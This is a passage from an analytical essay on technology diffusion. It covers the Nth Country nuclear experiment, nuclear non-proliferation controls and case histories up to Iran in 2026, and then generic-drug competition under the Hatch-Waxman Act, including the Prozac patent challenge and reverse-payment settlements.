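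Livermore expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three, with the physicists working part-time. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" told them they could afford only one fissile material, plutonium or uranium. They chose plutonium, partly because it posed the harder design problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that a real government might care more about quick results. In April 1967 Livermore assessed the finished design on paper, in a "hypothetical test". The physicists concluded that their fission design was credible without a real explosion, but that they could not design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

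Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that the experiment proved as much as people often claim. The censors removed nearly everything that would tell us whether the design worked, and the surviving fragments of the reviewers' critique are unfavourable. Livermore's calculations differed from some of the physicists' numbers, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The main evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence that the design was a success, but also no proof that it was a failure.

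The documents the National Security Archive released in 2025 weaken the first half of that conclusion. When Dobson and Selden briefed government officials after the experiment, Frank introduced it as a success and said this fact was not secret. A State Department notice for one briefing also described the design as workable. But neither document gives a yield or explains what counted as success, and a laboratory may well judge its own experiment generously. Wellerstein's guess of a few kilotons at most, much less than the Hiroshima bomb's yield, could still be right.

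Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They had advantages that a small country might lack, including good computers and a large technical library. But a government could employ more than three people, let them talk to experienced engineers and pay them to work full-time.

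The experiment tested only design. Nobody had to produce plutonium, manufacture parts or handle dangerous materials safely, and Wellerstein notes that a design on paper is a long way from a bomb. In an appendix to Livermore's 1967 report, C. R. Henry estimated that plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Over ten years, the total is $160 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in 2023 dollars. South Africa spent about the same by the higher estimate, but this is partly coincidence, since its programme used uranium and took longer to make fewer weapons.

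According to the report, designing the bomb took the imaginary country about three years of one physicist's time. At a generous $50,000 a year for salary and support, that is $150,000, or about a tenth of one percent of what the country would have spent on plutonium. By the 1960s, knowledge of how to design a bomb had therefore spread much further than the ability to make one. A country with that knowledge still needed money and several years to build a bomb.

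## Why few states built a weapon that many could afford

In March 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that without a test ban treaty there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He thought a President in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

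Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined the first four. South Africa gave up its weapons. The historian Francis Gavin notes that many other countries have the capacity to build a bomb (Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*). Kennedy was describing what would happen if governments did nothing, so the low number doesn't prove him wrong. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.

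Cost does not explain why so few states built nuclear weapons. South Africa built its bombs for roughly a twenty-fifth of what the Manhattan Project cost, and dozens of countries now have bigger economies than South Africa had then. Hymans (2012) points out in *Botching the Bomb* that China succeeded while poor and suffering from famine, whereas Iraq and Libya spent vast sums of oil money over decades and failed.

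A government that is considering a bomb has to weigh more than the price of the programme. Let *b* be the value it puts on having the weapon, *c* the cost of the programme, *q* the chance that other governments find out and punish it, and *s* what it would lose if they did. It has a reason to build when

*b > c + q × s*

Suppose the programme costs $1.5 billion, about as much as South Africa's in today's money, in a country whose economy produces $500 billion a year. If punishment would cost 1% of output for ten years, *s* is $50 billion, and with an even chance of punishment the expected loss is $25 billion. Making the bomb free would cut the total from $26.5 billion to $25 billion, less than 6%. A country that trades little has less to lose from punishment, so a cheaper bomb matters more to it. The model is crude, since no one can put a dollar value on national survival, but it shows why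 a large fall in *c* could leave most governments' decisions unchanged.

### Keeping the means out of reach

According to supply-side explanations, governments wanted the bomb but could not get what they needed to build it. Most controls restrict fissile material, which is the bottleneck in building a bomb, or the equipment for making it.

The legal basis for these controls is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that their declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament,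 and all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Exporting countries also coordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its guidelines include a common control list of equipment, materials and software that could contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive or to uninspected fuel production.

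Hymans thinks the treaty closed off the simplest routes to a bomb but became a major obstacle only in the 1990s. By then suppliers had lengthened their control lists, Western governments had become serious about enforcing them, and inspectors had begun to look for things they had not been shown. Countries had been finding the bomb harder to build for at least twenty years before that, so he concludes that the treaty cannot fully explain the difficulty. His argument is persuasive about inspections but less so about export controls, because suppliers had started to coordinate in the 1970s.

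Governments have also used force and sabotage. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 and a secret reactor site in Syria in 2007, and in 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged nuclear equipment in Iran. The attack on Syria apparently set its programme back a long way. But Hymans argues that the Osirak attack backfired. Saddam Hussein had only vague intentions of building a weapon before it, but afterwards he released his best nuclear scientist from house arrest and committed Iraq to building one.

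### Reducing the wish for a bomb

According to demand-side explanations, most governments could have built a bomb but decided it was not worth it. Alliances are one reason, because a country under an American nuclear umbrella already has some protection, which it could lose by building its own weapons. In the 1970s the United States used the threat of that loss to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. Britain and France were also American allies but built bombs anyway, partly because their leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs.

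Penalties are another reason. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, even though they had trained engineers, reactors and an excuse to buy equipment. Among the countries that did seek weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Penalties may explain both findings.

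In Miller's view, an energy programme makes a bomb easier to build but also makes the builder easier to catch and easier to hurt. Intelligence agencies can watch its foreign purchases and reactors, and inspectors usually have access to the sites. A country that depends on foreign suppliers for its electricity also loses more if they stop selling. In the formula, *c* falls but *q* and *s* rise. He partly credits officials who feared from the start that nuclear energy would spread the bomb, so their prediction may have helped prevent what it predicted. Kennedy's warning may have had a similar effect.

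The influence of norms is harder to assess. The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and almost every country has since signed a treaty that condemns their spread. But a government with no serious enemy gives up little by obeying the norm, so we can't tell from its compliance how much the norm influenced it.

### Kemp's argument against relying on controls

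R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, made the best-known argument that technology controls no longer have much effect. He based it on the gas centrifuge, the machine that most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that his team had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen of the countries he studied had developed centrifuges independently.

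Kemp then asked why so many had succeeded. A basic centrifuge is a 1960s design, and in the 1950s and 1960s only a few countries had the engineering and manufacturing tools to make one. Those tools have since become ordinary. He concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly all states can now build a basic machine without foreign help or any part that exporters control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarises his view as being that a country's ability to build a bomb does not depend on what it can import.

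The plants are also much cheaper than before. Milan's blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes Kemp's estimate that in 2014 a plant able to supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million, with a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Kemp also says a secret plant is extremely hard to detect. If he is right, enriched uranium is no longer much of a chokepoint, because many countries can make it without outsiders easily noticing.

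He concluded that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons countries want the bomb. They could reduce the security threats that make a country feel it needs one and strengthen the norms that make a leader look like a villain for seeking one. He said that half-century-old controls cannot hold up forever.

The $20 million estimate covers only a plant built by a team that already knows how to build and run one. It leaves out the years of failed machines before that, the weapon itself and the cost of keeping the project secret. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. The countries in Kemp's study are also not a random sample. Several, like Italy and Sweden, were industrial countries with good engineers, so their success is only weak evidence about a country with few engineers, though the government studies may provide more evidence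 about that.

Kemp himself also accepts that a country has to know how to run a research and development programme. Domestic political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held the work back in Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects such problems to stop a small number of countries in future, and thinks technology controls can make them worse. So even if controls barely slow a well-run programme, they can still delay a badly run one.

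Miller reviews several statistical studies which suggest that capacity still matters. They found that countries were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if they had more agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation, had received sensitive nuclear help or IAEA technical aid, or had more uranium, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers. But governments that already want a bomb are also the most likely to ask for nuclear help, so these results may partly reflect the wish for a weapon.

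### Slower and less successful after 1970

Hymans found that later weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones, although they should have finished sooner if the technology had become easier. All seven countries that started a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started one after 1970, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans counts a project as dedicated if it followed from a clear commitment at the highest political level, as opposed to tentative research or a diplomatic bluff.

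Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference in success, even with only seventeen cases. If every project had had the same chance, the probability that all seven early ones would be among the ten successes is about 0.6%. Hymans counted Iran among the ten later starters although its programme had not ended, and leaving it out raises the probability to about 1%.

The difference in speed is based on only three later successes, which must be South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. By the dates given earlier, those programmes took an average of 18 years, or about 15 if we count Pakistan's only until it could probably have assembled a device. Even the shorter average is twice as long as the early programmes took.

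Hymans blames management for the failures. A weapons project needs large numbers of skilled people to cooperate and to report problems honestly, and they do this best when their bosses respect their professional judgement. Even Stalin's government left its physicists a good deal of autonomy. Most later projects were run by authoritarian governments with weak civil services, whose leaders relied on fear and greed to motivate their scientists. Hibbs (2013) agreed in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, that good organisation would probably make all the difference between getting the bomb and failing.

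A change in the kind of country that tried to build the weapon could also explain Hymans's findings. Most early projects belonged to powerful countries with strong science. By the 1970s, allies, trade and a treaty obligation gave many of the other countries with strong science reasons not to try. The countries that still tried mostly had serious enemies or few friends, and many also had weak institutions. On this view, the later projects went badly because they were badly managed, and so many of them were badly managed because many better-run countries had reasons not to try.

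This would also explain how Kemp and Hymans can both be right. Kemp found that many countries could make centrifuges, but most of them did not want a bomb. Hymans studied countries that wanted one, and many of them could not manage the project.

### Pakistan, Libya, Iraq and North Korea

Pakistan started its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and India's nuclear test two years later gave it a stronger reason to continue. Abdul Qadeer Khan's stolen enrichment technology and European suppliers gave it the means. Export controls did not stop Khan, since many of the parts he needed were ordinary industrial goods, and American sanctions did not stop Pakistan either. The case supports Kemp's doubts about controls, but Pakistan relied on too much foreign help to show that countries can easily do without it. Pakistan also fits Hymans's rule poorly, because it was a developing country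 under military government for much of the time, although Khan's laboratory had a lot of independence.

Khan then sold centrifuge technology to other countries, as he confessed on television in 2004. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. This was a new kind of diffusion, in which a follower got its equipment from another follower instead of from a leading country.

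Libya is the best evidence for Hymans's argument. It bought everything Khan offered but could not "put them together and make them work", according to a US government report that Hymans quotes. After Muammar al-Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Buying the equipment saved Libya the cost of developing it but did not supply people who could use it, so the technology was cheap to copy only for a country that already had good engineers.

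Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme partly to end Libya's isolation, and in 2011 rebels with Western air support overthrew and killed him. Kemp listed American support for the Arab uprisings among the events that could make governments reconsider the value of nuclear weapons. Penalties and rewards reduce demand for these weapons only if governments expect other countries to keep their promises.

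In Iraq, Saddam Hussein put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1980s. One team leader thought his first working centrifuge would take two years, but he told Kamel one year because he was afraid of him. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke in its first test. Kamel also made scientists duplicate each other's work and demanded major technical changes that made earlier work useless.

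After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq were surprised to find large, well-equipped secret facilities. Hymans estimates that a motivated professional team could have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years, but believes that the programme had already collapsed from within. Iraq is therefore evidence that bad management held the programme back and that controls did not, since the equipment got in anyway. We don't know whether the programme would have recovered under a better manager, because the war and the inspections that followed ended it.

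North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans judges that the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that the country had one or two weapons. Hymans told The Diplomat in 2012 that after at least 30 years North Korea had shown only minimal explosive capacity and still had no operational arsenal. It has carried out at least four more tests since then, including a far more powerful one in 2017, and outside estimates now credit it with dozens of weapons, so bad management delayed the program but did not stop it. Sanctions had less effect than they would have on a trading country because North Korea had few foreign ties to lose.

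### Capability that stays unused

A scientist who can buy the speed of a 1990s supercomputer for a few thousand dollars will normally do so, but many countries that can afford a 1945 bomb have decided not to build one. This condition is called nuclear latency, and Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry under inspection, is the usual example. Kemp says that most countries with centrifuges seem satisfied with having the option to build a bomb in case they need it later, which he thinks is much better than having more active arsenals.

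A government that could build a weapon but has not done so can threaten to build one, and can wait longer before deciding because it would need less time to finish. Its neighbours have trouble telling whether it is keeping its options open or preparing to build. The relevant lag for such a country is the time from the political decision to the finished weapon, so it depends much more on what the government has already built than on the falling cost of technology.

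Estimates of that lag are often too short. Hymans notes that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and that officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015. North Korea's failed first test shows that even a country with enough plutonium may not have a usable weapon. We can therefore only guess how many countries could build a nuclear weapon quickly, though we can count those that own one fairly accurately.

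### Iran and the treaty since 2025

In recent years Iran has come closest to turning its latent capability into a weapon, although it has long denied wanting one. Before June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to bomb grade and far above the 3.67% limit in a 2015 agreement that no longer applies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran needed a working enrichment programme to produce that stockpile, so its slow progress must be at least partly due to choice, sabotage and diplomacy, as well as to the mismanagement that Hymans expected to hold it back.

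Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. They destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA that year and has never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second American and Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The intense fighting wound down in April, but negotiations on limits to Iran's nuclear work never started.

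The attacks seem to have made Iran's programme much harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites, although it allowed two recent visits to its Bushehr power station. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

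The strikes raised *c*, since Iran would have to repair or replace its plants. But they probably also raised *b*, because Iran has a stronger reason to want a deterrent after two nuclear-armed countries attacked it twice in a year. Excluding inspectors lowers *q*, and threats of sanctions or attack deter a country less when it has already suffered both. Hymans warned in 2012 that air strikes and assassinations would unite Iran's scientists behind leaders they might otherwise resent, as he thinks the bombing of the Osirak reactor did in Iraq. Iran is not known to have built a weapon, so we can't yet tell which effect is stronger.

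The fighting also damaged the treaty. In May 2026 the parties ended their five-yearly review conference without an agreed statement, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that much of the deadlock was over one sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

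Iran was not the only obstacle. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but several countries were prepared to do so in 2026, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and the conference president dropped a paragraph on North Korea in the hope of agreement. NTI's *Three Strikes* also mentions China's rapidly growing arsenal and the expiry of the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations are unchanged. But countries without nuclear weapons accepted those obligations in exchange for a promise of disarmament, and she warned the nuclear powers not to assume that these countries would meet their obligations if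 the promise was not kept.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iranian politicians are now openly debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and change the country's nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee said that bills to leave were already registered and that parliament would pass one quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). Another committee member said that the attacks had in effect already pushed Iran out (TASS, *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*).

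A formal exit would end Iran's legal duty to accept inspections under the treaty, but inspectors already have little access, so little might change inside Iran. The effect on its neighbours could be larger. Miller named Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as countries that were developing nuclear energy in a dangerous region and might have reasons to want weapons. An Iranian bomb test would strengthen those reasons. But all four have much more trade and closer ties with the United States than North Korea ever had, so they would have much more to lose by seeking weapons.

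## Diffusion by law: the Hatch-Waxman Act and generic drugs

Governments keep copies of new medicines off the market for some years and then make copying easy, whereas they have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading at all. In the United States, most of the rules for medicines come from the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors. The time limits in the act largely determine the diffusion lag for an American drug.

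A company that wants to sell a copy of a drug needs FDA approval and must avoid infringing any valid patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application date.

### Before 1984

Since 1962 a company has had to prove to the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Before 1984 the law had no separate procedure for copies of such drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act*. A generic maker had to submit its own full application, even if its drug was chemically identical to one already on sale. It could sometimes rely on published studies, but not every drug had enough of them, and the original maker's unpublished results were trade secrets. Generic makers therefore often had to pay for new studies to show what the FDA already knew from the original maker's application.

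Many drugs therefore had no copies even after their patents expired. Cook's 1998 study for the CBO, *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, found that only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic versions in 1983. That figure excludes antibiotics, which already had a shorter route to approval, and drugs from before 1962. The copies of top-selling drugs that did appear came on average more than three years after the patent expired.

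In 1984 an appeals court ruled that Bolar, a generic company, had infringed Roche's patent on a sleeping pill by starting tests on a copy before the patent expired. The ruling threatened to lengthen the delay, because generic companies would have to wait for a patent to expire before they could begin testing, giving the original maker extra years without competition. The original makers also had a complaint, because a patent's term kept running while they tested a drug and waited for the FDA to approve it.

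### The bargain

The Act let generic makers file an *abbreviated new drug application*, which requires proof of equivalent absorption, or *bioequivalence*, instead of new trials. Congress also overturned the Bolar ruling, so a generic maker can now do its testing while the patent is in force and be ready to sell on the day the patent expires.

In return, the original makers got back part of their lost patent time. Suppose that clinical testing took *T* years, the FDA's review took *R* years, and the patent had *P* years left at approval. The owner can extend one patent by

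*extension = the smallest of (T/2 + R), 5, and (14 − P)*

or by nothing if the patent already had 14 years left. For example, a company receives a patent two years after applying for it and starts clinical testing the same day. Testing takes six years and review takes 18 months, so the patent has 10.5 years left at approval. The first term gives 4.5 years, but the last term limits the extension to 3.5, and the company gets 14 years of protected sales. If testing had taken nine years instead of six, the extension would have been five years and the protected period 12.5. Three more years of testing would have cost the company only a year and a half of protection.

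The Act also created periods of *regulatory exclusivity*, during which the FDA may not accept or approve a competing application, even if no patent covers the drug. Congress has created further periods in other laws.

| Protection | Length | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 20 years from application, plus any extension | Other companies making or selling the drug |
| New active ingredient | 5 years, or 4 if the copier challenges a patent | The FDA accepting an application for a copy |
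| New clinical study | 3 years | The FDA approving copies for the use that the study supported |
| Rare disease | 7 years | The FDA approving the same drug for the same disease |
| Biologic (a medicine derived from living organisms) | 12 years | The FDA approving a copy |
| Studies in children | 6 months | Adds to existing patents and exclusivities |

Cook found that the average delay between a top-selling drug's patent expiry and its first generic fell from more than three years to less than three months. By 1998 nearly all top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic copies. She estimated that the growth of generics had cut the expected profits from an average new drug by about 12%, or $27 million in 1990 dollars. The patent extensions roughly made up for the faster arrival of copies, but not for the larger number of drugs that now faced them. Some of the lost profit had causes other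 than the Act, since most states already let pharmacists substitute a generic for a brand by 1980, and insurers had begun to encourage it.

In practice, a new American drug is usually on the market for about 12 to 14 years before its first generic arrives. The lag is similar for supercomputers, where the 500th-fastest machine takes 8 to 15 years to match a former leader. But Congress could change the drug lag by amending a few numbers in a statute.

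### A patent challenge, step by step

Generic makers sometimes challenge a drug's patents instead of waiting for the last one to expire. One of the best-known challenges involved Eli Lilly's antidepressant Prozac (fluoxetine).

A company with a newly approved drug must list the patents that a copy would infringe, and the FDA publishes them in a register called the *Orange Book*. A generic maker must address every listed patent in its application. For each one, it can state that the patent has expired, agree to wait until it expires, or claim that the patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. This last kind of claim is called a *paragraph IV certification*. Lilly had two patents that mattered. One covered fluoxetine itself and expired in February 2001. The other covered a use of the drug and ran until December 2003, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Lilly's Prozac Patent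 Ruled Invalid*.

The generic company Barr Laboratories applied to sell fluoxetine in December 1995 with a paragraph IV certification. After the FDA accepted the application, Barr notified Lilly on 28 February 1996. The patent owner has 45 days from the notice to sue, and Lilly sued on 10 April, 42 days later, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Barr challenges Lilly Prozac patents; fluoxetine ANDA accepted for filing in February*. Barr had not yet sold any fluoxetine, but the law treats the application as an artificial act of infringement so that a court can decide the dispute before the copy goes on sale.

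If the owner sues in time, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy for 30 months unless the generic maker wins sooner. The owner gets this *30-month stay* without showing that it is likely to win, which it would have to show to get an ordinary court order. Lilly's stay ended around August 1998, with the case unresolved. Once a stay ends, the FDA may approve the copy, and the generic maker can launch "at risk", before the courts have finally decided, according to the Congressional Research Service. Barr did not launch at risk, and because Prozac brought in about a quarter of Lilly's revenue, the damages could have been enormous if it had launched and then lost.

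An owner that misses the 45 days can still sue, but it gets no automatic stay. When Barr applied in September 2001 to copy a weekly version of Prozac, Lilly let the 45 days pass and did not sue until May 2006, according to BioSpace's *Barr Laboratories and Eli Lilly and Company Voluntarily Dismiss Patent Litigation*.

In the main case, a lower court upheld the later patent, but on 9 August 2000 an appeals court ruled its key claim invalid because Lilly had already patented much the same thing. Lilly's shares fell 29%, reducing the company's value by about $35 billion (Buffalo News, 2000). The court later withdrew its opinion and reached the same result by different reasoning on 30 May 2001, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2001). Lilly's remaining patent had expired by then, but Lilly had six more months of protection because it had tested the drug in children.

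Barr launched its 20 mg capsule on 2 August 2001, five years and eight months after applying. If the later patent had stood and received the six-month extension, the launch would have come about three years later. Prozac had been on the American market since the beginning of 1988, so it had been protected for about 13 and a half years.

The first company to file a paragraph IV challenge gets 180 days during which the FDA approves no later challenger. For fluoxetine, the generic version of Prozac, Barr shared this exclusivity with two companies that had been first to challenge on other strengths and forms. Pink Sheet's *The end of an era?* gives Barr's list price as $2.67 a capsule, 10% below Prozac's. In pharmacies, a month's supply of the generic cost $63.46, about 21% less than the $80.40 for Prozac, according to Psychiatric News' *Generic Fluoxetine a Big Hit With Drug Benefit Managers*.

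The large price cuts came after the 180 days ended in January 2002. *Generic Fluoxetine and Choice of Antidepressant Medication* reports that the average cost of a day's treatment at US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres fell from $1.47 to $0.08 once generic fluoxetine became available there in May 2002. So the challenge brought generic copying forward by about three years, but patients and insurers waited another six months for most of the benefit.

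### Who sues, and who wins

Congress offered the 180 days because a successful challenge helps every generic maker, while the challenger alone pays for the lawsuit. If a drug sells for $1 billion a year and the first generic takes half the volume for six months at 25% below the brand's price, the generic maker's revenue is about $188 million. If the lawsuit costs $10 million and the pills cost little to make, the challenge is worth bringing even when the chance of winning is only a little over 5%.

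The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, studied patent challenges by generic makers from 1992 onwards. FTC (2002) reported that brand-name companies sued the first challenger over 72% of the drugs, and that generic makers won 73% of the cases that courts had decided by June 2002. It also found that the share of generic applications seeking entry before the patents expired rose from 2% in the 1980s to about 20% from 1998 to 2000.

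These figures suggest that many of the disputed patents were weak, so a company could have kept copies out for years with a patent that courts would not uphold. However, generic makers choose which patents to attack, and the parties settle some disputes before a ruling, so a 73% success rate in decided cases does not mean that 73% of drug patents are bad. Competition Policy International's *Generic Drugmakers Will Challenge Patents Even When They Have a 97% Chance* argues that the 180 days reward a large number of poor cases. It cites the Commission's own later finding that generic makers would profit from challenging the patents on nearly 90% of brand-name drugs. The reward probably encourages both good and poor challenges, since a prize big enough to make a company attack a doubtful patent on a drug with low sales will also make long shots against a best-selling drug profitable.

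### Shares and prices

Generics made up 19% of US prescriptions filled in 1984, 33% in 1990 and 52% in 2002, according to a presentation by PhRMA (2026), the brand-name companies' trade association. In 2025 they made up 89% of prescriptions but only 11.6% of prescription drug spending, according to the Association for Accessible Medicines' *2026 Savings Report* (2026). The two trade associations' figures for the share of prescriptions agree closely, even though their interests are opposed.

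Americans spent $106 billion on about 4 billion generic prescriptions in 2025, or roughly $26 each, and $804 billion on 485 million brand-name prescriptions, or about $1,660 each. Many of the brand-name prescriptions were for expensive new drugs that have no copies, so the gap does not measure how much cheaper a copy is than its original. The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic makers, also claims that generics and biosimilars (copies of biologics) saved $496 billion in 2025, equal to more than half of all American spending on prescription drugs. Such estimates generally compare the price of each copy with that of its original, which exaggerates the savings because many patients would have gone without the drug at the original price.

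The discount depends heavily on how many companies make a generic version. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter 2019), an FDA analysis, covers 181 drug products that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017. It compares manufacturers' average price for the generics with the brand's price in the three months before the first generic appeared.

| Number of generic makers | Median discount | Range for the middle half |
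|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 26–55% |
| 2 | 54% | 39–65% |
| 4 | 79% | 69–85% |
| 6 | 94% | 89–96% |
| 10 or more | 99% | 98–99% |

Across all cases with six or more makers, the discount was more than 95%. But 61% of the monthly observations came from drugs with only one or two generic makers. The end of exclusivity allows copies, but the price falls close to the cost of production only if several companies decide the market is worth entering, which may never happen for a drug with few patients.

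The table also probably overstates how much one more competitor lowers the price. Big markets attract more companies, and large sales may lower prices for other reasons, such as cheaper production in bulk. Conrad and Lutter reduced this problem by studying only recent launches but could not remove it. Their prices also leave out the payments that manufacturers make to the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, and these may be larger for brands.

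### Patent thickets

Each patent has a fixed expiry date, but a company can obtain more patents on a new tablet coating, a new dose or a way of manufacturing the drug. It can list some of these in the Orange Book years after the original. Before 2003, a newly listed patent could start another 30-month stay. According to FindLaw's *FTC Brushes Off Bristol's Attempt to Scrub Generic Competition*, Biovail acquired patents relating to its heart drug Tiazac at the last moment and listed them. It settled with the FTC in 2002. The FTC recommended allowing only one stay per generic application, and Congress largely adopted that rule in 2003.

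The rule did not limit the number of patents. Suppose a copier has an 80% chance of defeating each patent and must defeat all of them to sell its product. If the outcomes are independent, it succeeds 80% of the time with one patent, 33% with five and 11% with ten. In reality the outcomes are not fully independent, because an argument that defeats one patent may also defeat a similar one, but the cost of fighting each patent still adds up.

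The best-known *patent thicket* protected Humira, AbbVie's arthritis drug. The drug's main US patent expired in 2016, but AbbVie had obtained more than 100 US patents on it. Competitors launched copies in Europe in 2018 but waited until 2023 in the United States, under settlements with AbbVie. A US appeals court rejected a claim that this broke competition law, partly because the law does not cap the number of patents a company may own.

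According to the Congressional Research Service's account of the listing disputes, defenders of such patents reply that improvements are real inventions. A weekly pill may be worth having, and a patent on it does not stop other companies from copying the daily one. This defence works when the old version is still a good substitute, but it is weaker when the later patents cover the way of making or using the same product, because a generic manufacturer then cannot sell the old version without challenging those patents.

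### Payments for delay

Patent cases often end in settlements, and in some of them the brand-name company pays the generic maker to stay out of the market. Lawyers call this a *reverse payment* because the company accused of infringement would normally be the one to pay. Both companies can profit from the deal, at the expense of patients and insurers, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. Suppose a brand-name company earns $1 billion a year alone, but after a generic arrives it would earn $400 million and the generic maker $150 million. Each year of delay then gives the two companies an extra $450 million to share. If the brand-name company pays the generic maker $250 million a year, it is $350 million better off than it would be with competition, and the generic maker is $100 million better off.

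In *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court considered payments by Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, to companies that had challenged its patent. Solvay said it was paying for services, including help with marketing. Lower courts had held that such a deal was lawful as long as it kept generic copies out for no longer than the patent would have. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. It reasoned that a large payment without a good explanation suggests the owner doubts its patent and is paying to avoid competition.

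But the Court rejected the Commission's request to presume that these payments are illegal, so judges have to weigh each deal's effects on competition. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a valid patent already entitles its owner to exclude competitors, so a settlement within its term takes nothing from consumers. A cautious owner might also pay to protect a strong patent, since avoiding even a small chance of losing a billion-dollar product is worth a lot. That objection is fair for modest payments, but it doesn't explain why a challenger with a poor case should receive hundreds of millions of dollars.

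A brand-name company can also compensate a challenger without cash. It may sell its own product under a generic name, as an *authorized generic*, and doing so during the 180 days takes away much of the first challenger's reward. A promise not to do so can therefore be worth as much as a cash payment. Since 2003 companies have had to file many of these agreements with the competition authorities, so regulators can at least see them.

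### Slower copies of biologics

Hatch-Waxman works best for drugs with small, simple molecules. Biologics, such as antibodies and other proteins, are much larger molecules made in living cells. A competitor cannot make an exact copy, so it has to show that the differences do not matter, which takes much more work than proving bioequivalence. Congress created a shorter approval route for these *biosimilars* in 2010, and the FDA approved the first one in March 2015 (Long 2026).

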